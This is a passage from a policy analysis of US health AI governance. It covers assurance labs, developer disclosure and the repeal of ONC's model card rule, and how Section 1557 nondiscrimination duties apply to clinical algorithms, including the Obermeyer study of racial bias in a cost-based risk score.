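In October 2024, CHAI had still not settled who the labs' customers would be or who would pay, and about 80 people from its member organisations raised both questions at a meeting in Las Vegas. At the time, Anderson was telling reporters that two labs would be running by the end of the year. The idea collapsed early in 2025. Anderson, who now calls the labs a misstep, told Fierce Healthcare that one turning point was a conversation with a very well-resourced hospital that was spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of models. He concluded that hospitals wanted help monitoring AI tools after deployment more than help testing them before purchase.

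Something like a lab opened in May 2025. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI collaborators open shop to validate algorithms* describes a partnership between the software company BeeKeeperAI and two medical schools, Mount Sinai's in New York and Morehouse in Atlanta. Developers of heart failure algorithms could pay to test them on the schools' patient data. The partnership fell well short of the 2024 plan because developers could decide whether to publish their results, and it couldn't test a tool on data from the hospital considering buying it. It had no models to test when it opened. Mount Sinai had also invested in BeeKeeperAI, the kind of tie that concerned the critics.

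In October 2025 HHS deputy secretary Jim O'Neill and FDA commissioner Marty Makary denounced CHAI in the *Washington Examiner* as a would-be regulator with ties to the Biden administration. They wrote that "we will not force taxpayers to fund assurance labs". Microsoft and Amazon left CHAI soon afterwards. In February 2026 CHAI told the companies it had certified to stop calling themselves certified while it rebranded the programme. The American Heart Association is working with the company Dandelion Health on a smaller lab for cardiovascular AI, but nobody is building a national network.

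### Trust, research and payment

The House hearing of 3 September 2025 differed from those of the previous Congress, when witnesses had called for detailed federal guardrails, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. Mello told the subcommittee that the main problem in health AI was low uptake, not a lack of innovation, and blamed a "foundational trust deficit". She said hospitals buy tools based on a sales pitch, and some "monitor" them only by checking that the software is switched on. She cited surveys in which 60% of US adults said they would be uncomfortable with their doctor relying on AI, and only a third trusted health care organisations to use it responsibly. Doctors also hesitate, she said, because they are usually held responsible when a patient is hurt.

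The surveys show that people are wary of AI, but not that their wariness keeps hospitals from adopting it. The 60% figure comes from a February 2023 Pew Research Center report, published before most patients had encountered these tools. Mello gives another explanation in her testimony, that many AI tools don't pay for themselves. If money is the larger obstacle, a requirement to vet and monitor every tool could slow adoption by making each one more expensive. She seems to have recognized this, because she asked for payment as well as rules.

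Mello's 2025 recommendations left out assurance labs, one of her main requests in 2024. She gave no reason for the change. She mentioned CHAI only in a footnote, as a source of designs for disclosure documents. She kept the proposed requirements for an AI governance process and for developer disclosure, and added requests for independent research and for changes to what Medicare and Medicaid pay for.

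The research would examine how tools perform in practice, with sponsors such as the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality and the National Cancer Institute. Mello wanted it to show where AI brings the most benefit, which precautions work, and how doctors and nurses behave when they use it. At the hearing she called the evidence base thin, according to a summary by AMCP (2025), an association for managed care pharmacy. Such studies could detect missed errors that laboratory tests on stored records can't, and publication would make the results available to small hospitals. But Mello conceded that clinical trials often can't keep up with AI. A vendor may have replaced a product by the time a study of it appears.

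Mello pointed out that a tool for reading scans can pay for itself because it lets a radiologist in private practice bill for more scans a day. Most other tools don't increase billing this way. Clinicians spend part of the time they save on checking the output, and hospitals are reluctant to fill the rest with extra patients for fear of worsening burnout. Even a cheap tool may be expensive to monitor. She wanted Medicare and Medicaid to help cover these costs, particularly for rural and children's hospitals, and had earlier made a similar suggestion to Grassley and Cornyn.

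Mello did not say what a tool must prove before Medicare pays for it. Two witnesses at the 2024 Senate hearing had been more specific. Peter Shen of Siemens Healthineers, which sells medical AI, asked for a separate Medicare payment for five years, based on costs that manufacturers supply. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician and researcher at Berkeley, wanted Medicare to base the price on how much a tool improves health for the money, and to pay only if the tool meets targets for accuracy and equity on data that its developer never used. Obermeyer's version gives developers much better incentives, but somebody independent has to run the test, or Medicare could pay hospitals to adopt tools that do not work. Obermeyer has an interest in this proposal because he co-founded Dandelion Health, which offers such testing.

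### What a developer should have to reveal

Mello bases her argument for disclosure on developers' incentives. She told the House that developers don't have to make any particular disclosures when they pitch a tool. Revealing a weakness may lose them a sale, and they face little consequence for concealing it because they can also disclaim liability. Some developers are open anyway, but she said a hospital should not have to be "sophisticated enough about AI to know what questions to ask". She favoured model cards, which are short standard documents describing how a tool was built, how it performed in tests and where it is known to fail.

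Her example was the ambient scribe, software that listens to a clinic visit, transcribes it and drafts a note for the patient's record. Hospitals usually tell clinicians to check the draft but give no guidance on what to look for. Suppose the developer discloses that the scribe does worse when the visit covers more than two health problems, when the patient brings someone along, or when the patient has an Indian accent. The hospital can then train clinicians to read the notes from those visits more carefully. A doctor with ten minutes to check 20 notes has 30 seconds for each. If she knows that four of them come from such visits, she can spend 90 seconds on each of those and 15 on each of the others.

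Mello also suggested that the hospital study whether clinicians catch the errors in these situations. It could record a sample of the visits, with the patients' permission, and compare each recording with the draft and with the note the doctor signed. Any mistake in both the draft and the signed note is one the doctor missed. If doctors miss many, the hospital could turn the scribe off for that kind of visit.

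All this depends on the developer having tested the scribe on accents and in crowded rooms. A law that only makes companies disclose what they know might discourage them from testing, so it would have to specify some of the tests. Jesse Ehrenfeld of the American Medical Association told KFF Health News that no standard existed in early 2025 for comparing the output of these products. The errors still take up clinicians' time. Tahir (2026), in *Trump and Kennedy Seek To Relax Safeguards for AI Healthcare Tools*, describes a psychotherapist at Kaiser Permanente who finds his scribe "not super useful" because he and his colleagues have to correct its notes.

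Obermeyer would ask developers to disclose less. He wants them to state exactly what an algorithm predicts, and he wants outsiders to test those predictions on new data, both overall and for protected groups. Buyers would not need to know how the model works, and developers could keep their trade secrets. This may be enough for a risk score, but the hospital with the scribe needs to know which visits the tool handles poorly, and an outside test would show that only if the testers checked for it.

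### The federal transparency rule

A federal rule had required some developers to disclose a good deal since January 2025, so Mello was too sweeping when she said that developers did not have to disclose anything in particular. The rule came from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the HHS agency that certifies electronic record systems. Certification is voluntary for vendors, but hospitals rely on it to take part in some Medicare programmes. Health IT Answers' *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency* reports that more than 96% of hospitals have certified systems.

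If a certified system came with a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, its developer had to give users 31 pieces of information about the tool. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists them by type, including who built and paid for the tool, which patients it was meant for, what data it had learned from, how well it performed and its known risks. Developers also had to manage those risks. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains that the duty applied to tools supplied as part of certified software. A hospital that bought an algorithm separately from another company might still not receive this information, and a scribe that only drafts notes may not have counted as a predictive tool.

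ONC proposed to abolish these "model card" requirements in December 2025. According to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*, ONC said they had no demonstrated clinical utility and did not fit the White House's policy of deregulating AI. The first reason is weak because the requirements had been in force for less than a year, which left little time to study their effects. Busy doctors may have seldom opened the information, but in Mello's example the relevant reader is whoever at the hospital plans the training and monitoring.

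ONC's final rule, released on 26 October 2026, removes 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria instead of the 34 ONC had proposed. Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, calls it significantly scaled back. But ONC did not scale back its proposals on AI. Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that the rule eliminates the model card requirement. It also ends the risk management duty. The changes take effect by 1 January 2027, according to ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026).

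Hospitals can still demand the same information in their contracts, and CHAI offers a voluntary model card for developers to fill in. Stanford can probably refuse to buy a tool without a completed card, but a rural hospital that relies on its health-record vendor for technical advice would have to question the same company that is selling it the tool.

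## Can the federal rule against discrimination make health AI fairer?

Hospitals and insurers can be legally responsible for a biased tool even if its developer has told them little about it. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. The HHS Office for Civil Rights (OCR) enforces the ban. On 6 May 2024 HHS published a rule implementing the ban, *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs and Activities* (2024), which includes a section on tools that guide patient care. That August Mello questioned whether it was fair to hold the tools' users responsible.

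### What the rule requires

The rule covers hospitals, insurers and clinicians that receive federal health money. Crowell's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care* (2024), a law firm's summary, notes that this money includes payments under Medicare Part B, which pays for doctors' services. The rule so covers ordinary doctors' practices, which have no conditions of participation. It doesn't cover a software company unless the company itself receives such money.

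A patient care decision support tool is anything, automated or not, that a covered organisation uses to support clinical decisions. Examples include a paper flowchart for emergency triage, a program that helps an insurer judge whether a treatment is medically necessary, and the heart-risk program that the FDA now leaves alone. But HHS left out tools for billing, administration and scheduling, so neither this rule nor device law covers the operating-room software that Mello worries about. HHS asked for comments in 2024 on whether to add such tools.

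A general ban on discriminating through these tools has applied to covered organisations since 5 July 2024. Since 1 May 2025 they have also had continuing duties to make reasonable efforts to identify the tools they use that take race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from using each one.

OCR explained what "reasonable" means in a letter of 10 January 2025, *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies*. OCR judges each case separately and prescribes no particular steps. It expects more of a large hospital with an IT department than of a small clinic. It also considers what was known about the tool at the time, what the developer had disclosed, whether the hospital had customised the tool, and whether the hospital had a process for evaluating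 such tools. Mello wants Medicare to require a similar process for AI governance.

OCR's simplest example is an equation that estimates how well a patient's kidneys work. An older version gave different results depending on whether the doctor entered "Black" or "non-Black", and its use led to fewer referrals to kidney specialists and fewer places on transplant lists for Black patients. A hospital can easily find that input and switch to a newer equation that leaves race out.

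### Should users or developers bear the duty?

Most tools are harder to inspect than the kidney equation. In *Antidiscrimination Law Meets Artificial Intelligence* (*JAMA Health Forum*, 2024), Mello and the law professor Jessica Roberts wrote that holding users responsible "raises questions about the rule's fairness". A hospital usually doesn't know what data a developer used to train a product. According to Crowell, OCR accepts this and does not require hospitals to obtain the data. But if a hospital knows or should know that a tool could discriminate, OCR expects the hospital to check public sources or ask the developer.

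Mello and Roberts also doubted that the rule would help the patients who most need it. In a passage reproduced by Stanford Law School, they called it "dispiriting" that the rule might achieve least in the hospitals and clinics on which those patients most depend. The flexible standard makes this more likely because it requires less of clinics with little money. That is fair to the clinics but gives their patients less protection. A strict standard, however, might lead those clinics to give up useful tools.

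Other work supports their worry about resources. *Empowering US healthcare delivery organizations* describes a lack of standard procedures for assessing bias and of staff to carry them out, and warns that uneven practice may favour well-resourced institutions. OCR assumed in its cost estimates that an organisation could review all its tools for discrimination in one hour. In *The future of algorithmic nondiscrimination compliance in the affordable care act*, La Cava, Cohen and Aysola (2026) think this estimate is probably too low by orders of magnitude, since experts took ten months to review a kidney risk model with only two variables.

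Other writers had objected to how the rule distributed responsibility. *Prevention of Bias and Discrimination in Clinical Practice Algorithms* (2023), a *JAMA* Viewpoint on the proposed rule, warned against placing a disproportionate share of the liability on health professionals. After HHS finalized the rule, Ratwani and colleagues recommended in *Addressing AI Algorithmic Bias in Health Care* (2024) that health care facilities, developers and regulators share the work of addressing bias.

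There are good reasons to keep some of the duty on users. The statute applies to those who receive federal health money, so OCR would probably need a new law to regulate most developers. A hospital also decides which patients a tool is used on and what happens when it flags one, and a developer can't monitor that from outside. Mello makes a similar case for local vetting. But hospitals have this duty without a right to the information they need to meet it. Her proposals for mandatory disclosure and assurance labs would have given them some of that information.

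The National Health Law Program, an advocacy group, opposes relieving users of the duty. In *1557 Final Rule Protects Against Bias in Health Care Algorithms*, the group welcomed HHS's refusal to create a safe harbour, a guarantee against liability, for organisations that use a tool as its maker intended. It feared that a safe harbour would let hospitals and developers blame each other when a patient is harmed. La Cava and his co-authors are more open to one. They want CMS or a similar body to convene experts to write a standard compliance guide, with lighter procedures for poorer providers and legal protection for those who follow it. Small hospitals would find such a guide more useful than OCR's list of options, but the protection should depend on continued monitoring, because a tool can become less accurate after it passes a review.

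HHS intended the rule to work alongside ONC's disclosure requirements for developers, but ONC is now abolishing those requirements, which makes the information harder for hospitals to get. Because OCR considers what the developer disclosed, the rule may require less of a hospital that receives less information. Developers then have little reason to look for bias, and hospitals can use the missing information as an excuse for not finding it.

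### An algorithm that did not use race

The best-known study of racial bias in a health algorithm shows how difficult the search can be. Ziad Obermeyer, who testified alongside Mello in 2024, and three colleagues published the study, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, in *Science* in 2019. They examined a commercial algorithm that selected patients with complex needs for extra help, such as attention from dedicated nurses. According to *AI Can Be a Powerful Social Innovation for Public Health*, the algorithm influenced the care of more than 70 million people.

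The algorithm used insurance claims to predict the cost of each patient's care in the following year. Obermeyer and his colleagues obtained its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. They used the patients' records to compare the health of Black and white patients who had the same score.

Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, where the hospital automatically identified patients for the programme, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because they had less access to care. Because the algorithm treated cost as a measure of need, it ranked Black patients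 too low. Correcting the disparity would have raised the Black share of the patients automatically identified from 17.7% to 46.5%. When the researchers worked with the developer to predict a combination of health and cost instead, the bias fell by 84%.

The algorithm did not take race as an input. La Cava and his co-authors cite it as evidence that auditing only tools with protected inputs will miss many biased ones. They call the problem proxy discrimination, in which a model relies on variables correlated with a protected characteristic. NHeLP raises the same objection and wants the two duties to apply to every tool.

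The duties may reach further than these critics suggest. The algorithm Obermeyer studied did use age and sex, and either is enough to bring a tool under the first duty. The hospital must then reduce "the risk of discrimination resulting from the tool's use". That wording is not limited to the characteristic the tool measures, so on that reading the hospital would have to consider racial bias too. Many clinical tools use age or sex, so the duties would cover a large share of them.

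Even so, a hospital could comply in good faith and miss the problem. OCR suggests, among other tests, checking whether a tool's output varies with the protected characteristics it measures. That test would reveal nothing about race for this algorithm. The hospital would have to compare the health of patients of different races with equal scores, as the researchers did, and would need enough patients of each race to do so.

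Neither duty would apply to a program whose only input is a chest X-ray, although La Cava and his co-authors report that some such programs have performed worse for underserved patients. OCR's letter is hard to reconcile with the rule's text. The letter names the pulse oximeter, a clip that estimates blood oxygen by shining light through the skin, as a device whose risks hospitals may have to reduce. The oximeter can give falsely high readings for patients with darker skin, but it doesn't take race as an input.

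The duties could also lead hospitals to prefer tools that leave race out, because they appear to need less checking, even when they are less accurate or less fair. La Cava and his co-authors point out that a developer sometimes has to use race to correct a disparity that other variables don't explain.

### Fair by which measure?

A hospital that finds a difference between groups still has to decide whether the difference amounts to discrimination. La Cava and his co-authors show why the answer may depend on the measure. In their simulation, 20% of one group and 50% of another have the condition that a tool is meant to predict. A tool that finds 80% of the people with the condition and wrongly flags 10% of the rest would flag 240 of 1,000 patients in the first group, and 160 of those flagged (67%) would have the condition. In the second group, it would flag 450 of 1,000 patients, and 400 of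 those flagged (89%) would have it.

The tool makes errors at the same rate in both groups, but its flags are less reliable in the first. The hospital could require a higher score before flagging anyone in the first group, but it would then miss more of that group's sick patients. More data would not remove this conflict as long as the condition is more common in one group. Developers may therefore fear that any design could break the rule. The paper suggests choosing the measure of fairness according to which error does more harm. If a missed cancer is much worse than an unnecessary biopsy, the hospital should focus on reducing missed cancers in every group.

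The rule also bans discrimination based on a combination of characteristics, such as race and sex together, which is even harder to detect. La Cava and his co-authors divided eight years of emergency department admissions at a large Boston hospital, 198,823 in all, into 270 groups by sex, race, age and language. To reliably detect a difference as large as 20% versus 50%, they needed at least 175 patients in each group, and only about 65% of the groups were big enough. Only about 20% were big enough to detect a difference of 40% versus 50%. A rural hospital would have far less data. They recommend first auditing tools that predict outcomes with well-documented disparities, whatever inputs those tools use, which would have put the algorithm Obermeyer studied near the top of the list.

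### The rule in late 2026

The provision on tools, 45 C.F.R. 92.210, remains in force. The main litigation over the 2024 rule has concerned its extension of the ban on sex discrimination to gender identity, which a federal court in Mississippi struck down on 22 October 2025 in *Tennessee v. Kennedy*. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) does not list the provision on tools among those affected. HHS said in June 2026 that it would continue to enforce the rule's protections against discrimination based on race, age and disability, and its remaining protections against sex discrimination.

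OCR shows little sign of enforcing the provision on tools. In spring 2025 the American College of Radiology said that HHS's removal of online compliance resources and a reorganisation had made its intentions less clear. PolicyRisk's *HHS Ditches Outdated Civil Rights Docs for Simpler Rules* (2026) does not list the AI letter among the several older guidance documents that OCR withdrew in January 2026. OCR does not appear to have announced any action over a decision support tool by early December. Its September findings against Duke under Section 1557, announced in *HHS OCR Releases Findings of Civil Rights Investigation into Duke* (2026), concerned medical school admissions.

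A change to a different civil rights rule may matter more. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin in federally funded programmes. In July 2026 HHS ended liability under its Title VI regulations for disparate impact, which means harm to one group from a practice that is neutral on its face, whether or not anyone intended it. For example, a cost-predicting algorithm can rank Black patients too low without anyone intending the bias. OCR will still treat statistical disparities as possible evidence of intent. La Cava and his co-authors had expected most lawsuits over decision support tools to rely on disparate impact.

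LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* notes that the change applies only to Title VI. But Section 1557 takes its ban on racial discrimination from that law, so a hospital could argue that this ban also excludes disparate impact. If the hospital won, the general ban might not reach the algorithm Obermeyer studied. The duty to reduce the "risk of discrimination" might also shrink, because discrimination would have a narrower meaning. A disabled patient excluded by a triage flowchart would have a stronger case, because Section 1557 takes its ban on disability discrimination from a different statute.

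Patients can sue under Section 1557, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private plaintiffs cannot bring disparate impact claims under Title VI, and courts may apply that limit to racial claims under Section 1557. La Cava and his co-authors thought the 2024 rule would last for some time because HHS would have to propose any repeal and take public comments. But HHS made its Title VI change without doing either, and it can choose not to enforce the provision on tools without repealing it.
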